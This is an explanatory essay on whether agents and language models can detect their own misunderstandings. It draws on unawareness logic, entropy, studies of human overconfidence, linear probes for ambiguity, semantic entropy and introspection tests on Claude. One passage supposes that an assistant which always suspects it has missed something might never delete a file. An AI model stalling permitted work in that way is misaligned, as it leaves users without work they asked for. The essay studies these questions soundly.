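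Believing that one is uncertain takes more than being uncertain. The agent must represent itself as not knowing which files the user means, and that belief can be false. An assistant that ends every reply with "I may have misunderstood you" expresses the belief even when the request was clear. A useful belief would be present when the agent is uncertain and absent when it is not, and only experiments can show whether language models have one.

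Being able to say what one has not understood takes more than knowing that one has not understood. An agent that knows only that it is unsure can stop, or reply with the equivalent of "Huh?". If it also knows that it is unsure whether "old" refers to the files' age or to the tool that made them, it can ask which the user meant. Students can often tell a teacher that they are lost but cannot say where.

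### Negative introspection

Economists and logicians often assume negative introspection, the principle that someone who does not know *p* knows that they do not know *p*.

To state it exactly, they list the possible states of the world and call the whole list Ω. An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which the employee means reading B. For each state ω, P(ω) is the set of states that the agent considers possible when ω is the true one. The agent knows an event E if E holds in every state it considers possible, so the set of states in which it knows E is

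K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}.

Negative introspection requires that ¬K(E) ⊆ K(¬K(E)) for every event E, where ¬ means "not". To see how an agent could satisfy this, suppose that the employee means A in one state and B in another, and that the agent considers both states possible whichever is true. The agent does not know in either state that she means B. Since that is true in every state it considers possible, it also knows that it does not know this.

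People do not satisfy the principle. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know. The example comes from an economist who overlooked the same thing when planning his own house.

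The principle can fail in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is misplaced certainty, in which the agent has thought of both readings but is sure that the employee meant A when she meant B. It does not know that she meant A, because she didn't, and it does not know that it doesn't know. The second is unawareness, in which the agent has not considered the correct reading. Suppose the employee meant reading C, which covers only the duplicates in one folder, because a colleague exported those files again last week and she thinks of the earlier copies as the old ones. An agent that never thought of C does not know that she meant it and does not know that it doesn't know.

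### Unawareness

*Unawareness*, Schipper's (2014) survey of the field, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. An agent that lacks information can describe the possibilities but cannot tell which is actual, whereas an agent that lacks conception has not thought of at least one of them.

Dekel and colleagues explain the difference with a doctor in the 1940s who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known at once that she did not know. She was unaware only because nothing had prompted the thought. Mentioning the missing possibility therefore ends unawareness, but it does not automatically bring knowledge. In a logic by van Ditmarsch, French and Velázquez-Quesada, becoming aware of a proposition and finding out whether it is true are separate steps. If the employee's colleague mentions duplicates,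 the agent becomes aware of reading C and is then only uncertain about it.

Dropping negative introspection seems to let the standard framework describe unawareness. Dekel and colleagues show why with a story about Sherlock Holmes. If a man had broken in during the night, the dog would have barked (state *a*). If a dog had got in, the cat would have howled (state *b*). Neither animal made a sound, so Holmes concludes that there was no intruder (state *c*). Watson does not see that the silence means anything and still considers all three states possible, so P(*a*) = {*a*}, P(*b*) = {*b*} and P(*c*) = {*a*, *b*, *c*}. In state *c*, Watson does not know that a man broke in. He also does not know that he doesn't know, because he cannot rule out state *a*, in which he would know.

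So far Watson looks like someone unaware of a human intruder, but the description fails when we ask whether he is aware of his own unawareness. He is unaware of a human intruder only in state *c*, so the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the set {*c*}. There is no state in which he knows {*c*} to be true, so in every state he knows that he does not know it. This gives him some knowledge about {*c*}, which makes him aware that he is unaware of a human intruder. A person may suspect that he has overlooked something, but he cannot know that he has overlooked the possibility of a human intruder without thinking of that possibility.

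### What the 1998 theorem rules out

No cleverer choice of P would help. Dekel and colleagues proved this from three conditions on what it is to be unaware:

- *Plausibility.* An agent that is unaware of an event does not know the event, and does not know that it does not know it.
- *KU introspection.* An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- *AU introspection.* An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

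The standard framework adds a fourth condition, necessitation, under which an agent knows whatever is true in every state. For example, the agent knows that the employee either meant C or did not.

Now suppose that the agent is unaware of C. By AU introspection, it is unaware of its own unawareness of C. By plausibility, it does not know that it fails to know about this unawareness. But KU introspection makes that failure true in every state, and by necessitation the agent knows everything that is true in every state. The agent would have to know and not know the same thing, so it cannot have been unaware of C. With U(C) for the states in which it is unaware of C, and ∅ for the empty set, the proof is one line:

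U(C) ⊆ U(U(C)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(C))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Dropping necessitation does not solve the problem. In a second theorem, Dekel and colleagues replaced it with the much weaker assumption that an agent aware of an event knows the obvious truths about it, such as that the employee either meant A or did not. It follows that an agent unaware of even one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing. A standard model can therefore represent an agent that has thought of every possibility or one that has thought of none, but not one that has thought of A and B and missed C.

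Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the use of each state as both the analyst's description of a way the world might be and the agent's own. If the agent has missed something, its descriptions ought to be less complete than the analyst's.

The theorem shows a limit of a mathematical tool. Agents can still be unaware of things, and the three conditions may not hold for every ordinary sense of "aware". But the theorem matters to anyone who builds an assistant that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of readings, because the assistant then has only the designer's account of what users might mean and does not represent any reading the designer left out.

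### Models with room for a missing reading

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard model and attributes the contradiction to necessitation. Rathke argues that an agent with any real unawareness violates necessitation, so nobody can use that condition to refute the model, and that a revised version of the condition avoids the contradiction. But by the second theorem, someone who keeps the other three conditions must also deny that an agent aware of A always knows that the employee either meant A or did not.

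Most repairs separate what the agent can think about from what is true. The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern proposed the oldest in 1988, ten years before the theorem. They attached to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of, and counted the agent as explicitly knowing a sentence only if it was on the list and followed from the agent's information. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) still builds on this idea. Schipper objects that a sentence that follows from the agent's information but is missing from the list is a strange kind of knowledge, as if Isaac Newton had claimed to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it.

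Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, use several sets of states instead of one, some with a richer vocabulary than others. For the exports, the richest set would describe files by age, tool and duplication, and a poorer one would leave out duplication. An agent that reasons in the poorer set cannot formulate reading C. A model by the economist Li gives much the same result using questions. An agent that has in mind "Is it about age?" and "Is it about the tool?" but not "Is it about duplicates?" is unaware of C because it lacks that question.

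These models also allow one agent to know what another has missed. In Schipper's running example, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share knows that a lawsuit might cut the price by $20, and knows that the buyer has not thought of lawsuits. The buyer has thought of an innovation that might add $20, and knows that the owner has not. Neither can identify what they themselves have missed.

An agent can still know that it has probably missed something. The handbook chapter *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) reviews logics that express this with "there exists", so that an agent may think it possible that there exists a reading it is unaware of without being able to say which. In an early version, an agent could not, without contradiction, be unsure whether it was aware of everything, though this is surely the most common situation. The draft *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) extends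 the approach to cases where one agent knows that another is aware of something the first has missed.

*Ignorance of ignorance*, by the philosopher Kit Fine (2017), contains a related result that does not depend on unawareness. Someone is ignorant whether *p* if she knows neither *p* nor its negation, and second-order ignorant if she is ignorant whether she is ignorant whether *p*. Fine shows that, under quite plausible assumptions, nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant. The proof is short if one assumes that people who know something know that they know it. Anyone second-order ignorant about *p* must also be ignorant about *p*, because if she knew the answer she would know that she knew it. So if she knew that she was second-order ignorant, she could infer that she was ignorant about *p*, and she would then no longer be second-order ignorant. She can also escape the condition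 by checking what she knows.

### What a measure of doubt can show

With probabilities, an agent can measure its doubt. The usual measure is entropy, which for probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

in units called bits. With two readings, entropy runs from 0, when the agent is certain, to 1, when it thinks them equally likely. If the agent gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, the entropy is 0.72 bits. A system can compute this number and react when it is high, although how high it must be to justify a question depends on what a wrong deletion would cost. If the agent gives 0.98 to A and 0.02 to B, the entropy is 0.14 bits, and it will probably go ahead.

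Entropy measures how widely the agent has spread its belief, not whether the belief is right. If the employee meant B, the second agent is badly wrong and its entropy is still 0.14. If she meant C, both agents are wrong and neither entropy shows it, because each agent has divided all its belief between A and B. The first agent might still find out by luck, since its entropy of 0.72 may lead it to ask "By age or by tool?", and she may answer "Neither". The second agent is likely to delete thousands of files she wanted to keep.

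The entropy also depends on how finely the agent divides its list of possible readings. Suppose the first agent splits A into two equally likely versions, one that counts 90 days from a file's creation and one that counts from its last change. Its entropy rises from 0.72 to 1.52 bits. If both versions give every file the same status, the agent has no more reason to hesitate than before, even though its measured doubt has more than doubled. The entropy also leaves out doubt about any reading the agent has missed.

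### Whether a misunderstanding can be noticed from within

These results about unawareness suggest a more sweeping argument, on which nobody can notice a misunderstanding of their own while it lasts:

1. To the person who has it, a misunderstanding feels exactly like an understanding.
2. People can detect their own misunderstandings only by how they feel.
3. So people cannot detect their own misunderstandings.

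Because an AI system may have no feelings, "feels" can stand for whatever internal state makes it more or less confident. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

Experiments on people give the first premise considerable support. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked speakers to say ambiguous sentences with a particular meaning in mind, try to convey it, and then judge whether the listener had understood it. One sentence was "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either person could have the gun. The speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous. A university news report, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, gives figures for the 40 pairs tested. When speakers thought the listener had understood, the listener had misunderstood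 46 percent of the time. Speakers made the opposite error, thinking they had failed when they had succeeded, in only 12 percent of cases. Listeners misunderstood 39 percent of the sentences and were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Later studies made the task harder. Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, had speakers say phrases such as "What have you been up to?" with one of four intentions, ranging from simple curiosity to a suspicion of infidelity. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, used a similar task with recordings in familiar and unfamiliar languages. Listeners who did not know the language were given a translation of each phrase. Everyone chose among the same four intentions, so guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

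| Study | Listeners | Language they heard | Correct | Thought they were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Mandarin speakers | Mandarin | 44% | 85% |
| Lau and colleagues | English speakers | Mandarin | 35% | 65% |
| Ren and colleagues | Spanish speakers | Spanish | 42% | 89% |
| Ren and colleagues | Italian speakers | Spanish | 40% | 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | Italian speakers | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 26% | 54% |

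The Italians overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points in Spanish and 28 in the Chinese dialect. They did much better in Spanish, where they knew some of the words, but their estimate of their own success rose even more. In a second study by Ren and colleagues, Mandarin speakers did no better with the related Chinese dialect than with Spanish, but they overestimated themselves more with the dialect. This is worrying for users of language models, because the models have an excellent command of words. These figures are not rates for ordinary conversation, though, because the experimenters assigned the intentions at random, so context was no help, and the listeners could not ask anything.

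These listeners were aware of the correct reading because it was one of the four in front of them. Ren and colleagues suggest that once people had picked an intention, they did not adequately consider the other three. In ordinary life listeners get no such list, so they may also fail to think of the correct reading, which can add to the errors that these experiments measured.

Still, the first premise is not quite true. Lau and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between a listener's confidence and accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, but listeners tended to be a little less sure when they were wrong.

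### Trying to explain

The second premise is weaker, because people can do more than consult a feeling. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed this in 2002, in a test described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024). Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and a later estimate from two of the studies puts the drop at 0.49 standard deviations.

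People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One proposed reason is that they mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. Familiarity seems to worsen this overestimation too, since graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field but not how well they can explain everyday devices.

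The participants began with a feeling of understanding and lost some of it by trying to use what they knew. The original procedure included an expert's explanation, but ratings can fall without one. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain one item and then rate their understanding of every item again. Ratings also fell for items people had not explained. Someone who had struggled to explain zippers, for example, reported knowing less about how snow forms. Ratings can drop merely because people give them twice, so two of the three experiments included a group that explained nothing, and the effect held.

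An agent could do something similar by writing down which files it would delete and why each one counts as "old". If it cannot say whether a two-month-old file from the retired tool belongs on the list, it has learned that it does not know what she meant. This works well for finding gaps in a reading the agent already has, but it does not reliably produce a new reading. An agent that has only thought of A can explain A perfectly without thinking of an alternative.

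### Track records and anomalies

A listener can also know how often she has been wrong. Suppose the agent was 98 percent sure of its reading of each of a hundred requests, and users later corrected it on fifteen. It cannot tell from this whether it has misunderstood the present request, but it should no longer be 98 percent sure of its reading. Even if the argument is right that people cannot detect their misunderstandings, a track record can give them good reason to suspect one.

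Records like this usually understate the number of errors, because they include only the ones that were discovered. If the employee never notices that the files are missing, the agent counts a success. Such incomplete feedback may be one reason people remain overconfident after a lifetime of conversation, and Lau and colleagues list it among the possible causes.

Misunderstandings also tend to produce anomalies, events that should not happen if the reading is correct. Suppose reading A covers about 4,000 files and reading B about 3,500, and the employee adds, "It should only take a second, there are about a dozen." The remark fits neither reading. An anomaly is easier to notice if one has written down beforehand what to expect. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends exposing such illusions in science through preregistration, in which scientists commit to a prediction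 and a method before they see the data. The agent could similarly note that it expects thousands of files and no objections.

An agent can reason well with probabilities and still fail to notice an anomaly. Suppose the employee would make such a remark one time in a hundred, whether she meant A or B. The remark then favors neither reading, so the agent's belief stays at 0.8 and 0.2 and its entropy at 0.72 bits. To react, the agent must also check how improbable the remark was under the readings it had considered, or reserve some probability for readings it has not considered.

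Suppose it reserves 0.05 for "something else", which leaves 0.76 for A and 0.19 for B, and supposes that the remark would be fairly likely, say 0.3, if she meant something else. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "something else" after the remark is

(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.61.

The agent now thinks it probably has not understood her, though it still has no idea what she meant. This is a form of knowing that one does not know, and the argument implied that it was impossible.

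The 0.3 is a guess, since nobody can calculate how likely a remark is on a reading they have not thought of. Without an anomaly, a fixed reserve also does little. It raises the agent's entropy from 0.72 to 0.97 bits whether she meant A or C, so it does not pick out the requests on which something is missing. The agent can base the size of the reserve on its track record. If one correction in twenty used to reveal a reading that the agent had never considered, a reserve of 0.05 for the next surprise would be too high, because most requests bring no correction. Schipper reports the economists Grant and Quiggin's more general point that past experience supports the hypothesis that there are contingencies one is unaware of. Schipper also describes models in which traders who always think they may have missed something make no speculative deals, and an assistant with the same attitude might never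 delete a file.

### Correction from outside

The second premise also leaves out other people. When Keysar and Henly played recordings to observers who knew what the speaker had meant, the observers did not systematically overestimate how well the listeners had understood. In the exports case, the employee knows what she meant, so she can see an error that the agent cannot.

Often neither side notices a misunderstanding. In Lau and colleagues' pairs of Mandarin speakers, speaker and listener both believed they had succeeded 61 percent of the time, and in about half of those cases they were wrong. Feedback can also mislead. Lau and colleagues tell the true story of a Y. Bassok, who telephoned a travel agent for a ticket. When she asked for his first initial, he said "Y", and she replied, "Because we need it for the reservation." He realised she had heard "why", explained that Y was his initial,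 and spelled out his surname, ending with "O, K". She took the last two letters to mean "OK", said OK back, and sent a ticket for Y. Bass.

An agent can seek correction even if it has never thought of the correct reading, though a question in Plato's *Meno* makes this seem puzzling. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something when they do not know what it is, or recognise it if they come across it. An agent unaware of C cannot ask whether the employee meant C, but it can describe what it is looking for as whatever she wants deleted, and it can recognise the answer because she gives it. It could ask her whether there is another way to pick out the files, or show her the 4,000 files it is about to delete. She will see at once that the list is far too long, even if it has never occurred to her that her words were unclear.

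## Signals inside a model, and what it says about its own understanding

So far, we have assumed that the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to reading A (files older than 90 days) and 0.2 to reading B (files made by the retired tool). A real language model doesn't keep a list of readings with a probability for each. To find out whether it carries any information that a request is unclear, researchers have to examine its internal activity, how its answers vary, or what it writes when asked whether it has understood.

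### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can record these numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier used to predict something about the text from the hidden state alone.

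To build a probe for unclear requests, a researcher would do the following:

1. Collect several hundred requests and label each one clear or unclear.
2. Run the model on each request, stop before it writes anything, and record the hidden state at one layer, either averaged over all the tokens or for the last token only.
3. Find a weight for each number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum tends to be high for unclear requests and low for clear ones.
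4. Test the probe on requests that played no part in choosing the weights.

If the hidden state is *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₙ, the probe's estimate of the probability that the request is unclear is

*p* = σ(*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>).

The *w*'s are the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers keep the probe simple because a weighted sum can do little more than read off what the model has already computed, while a powerful classifier might itself compute that a request is ambiguous. If the probe predicts well, researchers call the information linearly decodable.

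A probe that accurately separates unclear requests from clear ones can still mislead. If the unclear requests are also shorter, the probe may have learned to detect length. Even if it does detect whether a request is unclear, that doesn't show that the model uses this information.

### Neurons that respond to ambiguity

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) probed Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their questions came from two existing datasets. AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions, such as "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?", and rewrites that settle the meaning, here by adding "NBA". SituatedQA contains questions that depend on a time or place, such as "Who was the president in 1989?", which becomes clear with the addition of "in Russia". The researchers labelled the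 original questions ambiguous and the rewrites clear. They trained each probe on 400 questions of each kind and tested it on 1,000 of each.

The probes classified between 90.7 and 97.1 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. To find out how much of the hidden state the probes needed, Zhang and colleagues ranked its positions by the size of their weights in the probes and added random noise to the top few. Disturbing one position was enough to lower accuracy in Mistral and Gemma, while Llama required three. The same positions ranked highest in both collections, and new probes given only these positions did nearly as well as the full ones. Zhang and colleagues call these positions ambiguity-encoding neurons.

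The researchers tested whether the neurons affect what a model does by changing them. They compared the model's hidden states on 100 ambiguous questions where it had abstained, by declining or asking for clarification, with those on 100 clear questions, and computed the main direction in which the two groups differ. They then pushed the hidden state along that direction while the model processed 500 ambiguous questions that it had previously answered outright. The table shows the share on which it now abstained.

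| Model | Neurons changed | AmbigQA | SituatedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Mistral 7B | all | 68.8% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 52.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | all | 62.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 13.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 7B | all | 53.6% | 56.8% |

Pushing the same few neurons the other way made the models answer 17 to 56 percent of the ambiguous questions they had abstained on.

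These neurons therefore influence whether a model answers, but it is less certain that they represent ambiguity. Each clear question was made by adding detail to an ambiguous one, so the clear questions were longer and had more names and dates. The signal also appeared very early, with accuracy levelling off before the fifth layer in all three models. This fits a surface feature of the wording at least as well as a comparison of possible meanings. Zhang and colleagues also tested the neuron probes on 1,000 trivia questions, most of them unambiguous, and the probes classified 89 to 99 percent correctly. But trivia questions tend to be full of detail too. A harder test would include short clear questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and long ambiguous ones.

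The push has a similar problem, because the two groups of questions differed both in whether they were ambiguous and in whether the model had answered them. The push may simply make the model more likely to abstain. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the probe raised false alarms on clear questions, but they did not test the push on them. If the push also made the model refuse to answer a clear question, such as what the capital of France is, the neurons would control caution in general.

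Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, altered the hidden state of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, when it was about to give a wrong answer. This could make the model begin with the opening of a refusal every time, but only about a third of these openings led to a full refusal. Forcing the model to start with the same opening word, without altering its hidden state, gave the same rate. The alteration changed how the answer began, but there was no sign that it changed what the model represented about the facts. Zhang and colleagues judged whole responses, so their result can't be explained in quite the same way, but a change in behaviour after altering neurons is still weak evidence of what those neurons represent.

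### Ambiguity in company accounts

In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) built a test from 173 ambiguous questions about company accounts. One asks for Meta Platforms' operating income, which in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. In an appendix, they look for signs of such ambiguity inside four Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters.

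Wang and colleagues ran each question twice, once alone and once followed by context that settled its meaning, and took the average difference between the last token's hidden states. Along this direction, the two versions were almost indistinguishable through most of each model and separated sharply in the last few layers. Zhang and colleagues could detect ambiguity in the early layers. These findings need not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately a classifier could sort questions, while Wang and colleagues measured the size of a difference, and a small difference can be enough for a classifier. But the findings don't identify a single place where a model represents ambiguity.

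Wang and colleagues concede that the added context made the questions longer and changed their vocabulary, so the direction may partly reflect "the presence of added context". A second probe avoids this problem by classifying which kind of ambiguity a question has. In the two larger models, it distinguished questions that don't specify which part of a company is meant from those that don't specify which accounting definition is meant. It was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for always guessing the more common kind. This is better evidence, but the two kinds of question probably use different words, so the probe may be detecting vocabulary. Wang and colleagues list the missing controls: neutral context of the same length, a classifier that sees only which words occur, and a test on companies absent from the training questions.

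They also probed for a rarer ambiguity, over when a company counts revenue as earned. No model in their benchmark ever asked a user about it, yet the probes detected it more reliably than the other kinds, with an AUROC of 0.93 against about 0.77. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question of the kind it is meant to detect than to one that isn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models represent the ambiguity but fail to act on it. They add that the probes show the information is available, but that showing a model uses it would require further experiments, such as changing the hidden states.

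Even a perfect probe of this sort would show the company only that "Delete the old exports" is ambiguous, and perhaps that the word "old" causes the ambiguity. It would not show which files the employee meant or which interpretation the agent was about to follow.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

Users of commercial models usually cannot see hidden states, but they can measure a model's doubt from its answers. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same request differently each time. A tester sends the request many times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how evenly they are spread over the groups. The result, semantic entropy, is the entropy of the previous section applied to groups of answers. Without the grouping, "4,000 files" and "about four thousand" would count as disagreement. For an agent, the tester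 can group plans by the files they would delete, so that two versions of reading A that delete the same files do not add to the measured doubt.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Cole and co-authors found in 2023 that the diversity of a model's answers was a better sign of an ambiguous question than the probability it gave its answer or its own check of that answer. But diversity has more than one cause. Suppose the employee asks how many old exports there are, and half the agent's answers follow reading A and half reading B. Under B it always finds 3,500. Under A it cannot tell whether some files are 89 or 91 days old, and gives 4,000 half the time and 4,200 the other half. The three answers then have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an entropy of 1.5 bits. Writing *Y* for the answer and *R* for the reading, one can split this into

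H(*Y*) = I(*Y*; *R*) + H(*Y* | *R*).

H(*Y* | *R*) is the average entropy that remains once the reading is fixed. The entropy is 1 bit under A and 0 under B, so the average is 0.5 bits. The mutual information, I(*Y*; *R*), is the other 1 bit, which comes from not knowing which reading the employee meant. The agent can remove the half bit by checking the file dates, but it would need the employee's answer to remove the other bit, unless some record shows what she meant.

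Several methods try to make this split for real models. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) describes ICE, which has the model write several clarified versions of a question, answers each one, and measures how much the answers depend on the version. CLARA measures only how much the clarified versions differ in meaning. INTENT-SIM simulates what different users might have intended and computes the entropy over those intentions.

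All of these methods work only if the model produces the other reading at least occasionally. If it never does, the score can be low even when the request is ambiguous.

### Ambiguous to whom?

Tang and colleagues, in a paper from October 2026, distinguish between the answers a question has and the answers a model can offer. Their example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that has never come across the 1967 film can offer only the second.

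In their notation, W(*x*) is the set of answers that are correct under some reading of a question *x*, and M(*x*) is the subset that a particular model has a non-negligible probability of producing. The question has world ambiguity if W(*x*) contains more than one answer, and model ambiguity if M(*x*) does. If W(*x*) has two members and M(*x*) has one, the model has no alternative to weigh and may well be unaware in the sense of the previous section.

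Their method for estimating M(*x*), CircleClar, needs no access to the model's hidden states:

1. Ask the model several times to list every plausible answer, and merge the lists.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that this answer is the only correct one.
3. Put each rewritten question to the model several times, and keep the answer only if it comes back often enough.

The loop relies on a proper clarification having exactly one answer, which must also be an answer to the original question. If clarifications with the same answer count as equivalent, each correct answer corresponds to exactly one group of clarifications. Generating a clarification from an answer and then answering that clarification should therefore return the same answer if it came from a real reading of the question, but usually won't if the answer was made up. In the experiments, this check removed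 many wrong candidates and few right ones.

CircleClar recovered the answer sets best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, but with GPT-5.5 it found exactly the right set for only 20 percent of 1,000 AmbigQA questions. Gaps in the dataset's list of answers account for some of the failures. Most of the older methods, including ICE and INTENT-SIM, performed close to chance at detecting whether a question was ambiguous for the model being tested. Earlier studies had found that these methods do well at detecting world ambiguity, which is a different task.

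Tang and colleagues propose that a model should abstain if M(*x*) is empty, answer if it has one member, and ask for clarification if it has more. The rule for one member is doubtful. Suppose the agent recognises that "old" might refer to the retired tool but has no record of which files that tool made. Only reading A yields a list of files, so an agent following the rule would delete by age when it should ask. M(*x*) is a good account of the readings a model can work out an answer for, but, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out readings the model can recognise but not answer, including some the user would want it to consider.

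### Whether hidden states hold more than outputs reveal

A probe needs only one pass through the model, compared with the many that sampling needs. A probe would be even more valuable if hidden states held information that never reaches the output, because it could then catch misunderstandings that an observer who sees only the output would miss. Researchers disagree about how much of this information hidden states hold.

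Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that models encode information about whether their outputs are true, although what a probe learned on one skill did not carry over to others. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers. Other researchers found that rankings based on a model's internal activity placed correct answers above incorrect ones a relative 40 percent more often, on average, than rankings based on its output probabilities. Sometimes the internal ranking was perfect even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

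*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports that models make mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580, yet a linear probe can recover the sizes of such numbers from the hidden states of several smaller models with an error of about 2.3 percent. Because 570 and 580 differ by less than 2 percent, the probe might also get this question wrong.

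The study closest to the agent's situation is *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models register what a request requires. Choo and colleagues sorted requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need calculation, and whether they change anything, as a deletion does. Probes on four models got all three labels right for 92.5 to 94.8 percent of test requests. When the wording was misleading, as in a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contained the requested number, the probes did about 20 percentage points better than classifiers based on the text alone. The same models did substantially worse when they had to give the labels in words. Some of that gap may reflect unfamiliarity with the labels, because the probes learned the researchers' categories from 1,600 labelled requests, whereas the models were given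 four examples.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported that fifty labelled examples were enough to find a direction in the hidden states that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.58 for the probability the model gave the answer. The paper is now listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the earlier text cannot be taken as Armstrong and colleagues' current view. The answer's probability was also a weak baseline, because it is only one of many things an observer can learn from outputs.

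Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran a stricter comparison. They first predicted errors from everything available outside the hidden states: the question, the answer and its form, the probabilities of its tokens, and the agreement between repeated samples. Then they added the hidden states and measured the improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the gains in AUROC were modest but real, at 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for the other. On a task where two models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. These small gains are limited evidence that hidden states add little, because for one of the models the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement.

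Kazei compared probes with predictions from the question alone, since a probe that seems to detect ignorance may only have learned that questions about obscure films are hard. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of trivia questions. Kazei notes that Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions it tended to get confidently wrong, and that the reports on the other models describe nothing similar. How much a hidden state adds therefore depends heavily on the model, and perhaps on its training.

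Much of the disagreement comes from comparing hidden states with different things. Hidden states often hold more information than a model writes in a single answer, but they may add little to what a tester can learn from the question, many answers and the probabilities of those answers. The employee sees only one answer, so she misses any extra information in the hidden states, but a developer who can sample the agent fifty times may not need a probe to get it.

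These studies mostly concern whether an answer is true, not whether it is the one the user wanted. Both figures for Meta's operating income are correct, so a probe that detects false answers would not flag either one, even if the user meant the other.

### Asking the model

The simplest test is to ask the model whether it has understood. In 2022 Kadavath and co-authors had language models judge their own answers and argued that the models "mostly know what they know", as Kazei recounts. Armstrong and colleagues describe the judgements as partly calibrated. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. The models in those experiments are now several generations old.

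A model's confidence in an answer also may not reflect whether it interpreted the question correctly. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o reported 85 to 95 percent confidence on the ambiguous accounting questions but got at most about 20 percent of them right. Some of the answers were wrong under any interpretation. But a model can also be justifiably confident about Meta's income from its apps when the user wanted the figure for the whole company.

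A model's report of doubt could come from more than one source. People seem to have privileged access to some of their own states. Someone with a headache, for example, knows about it in a way nobody else does. A model that writes "I'm not sure which exports you mean" might similarly be drawing on its internal state, or it might have judged from the words alone that the request is ambiguous, as any reader could.

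In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude models have privileged access to their own internal states. They recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as shouting, and added it to the model's hidden state during an unrelated exchange. They then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, in some cases before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

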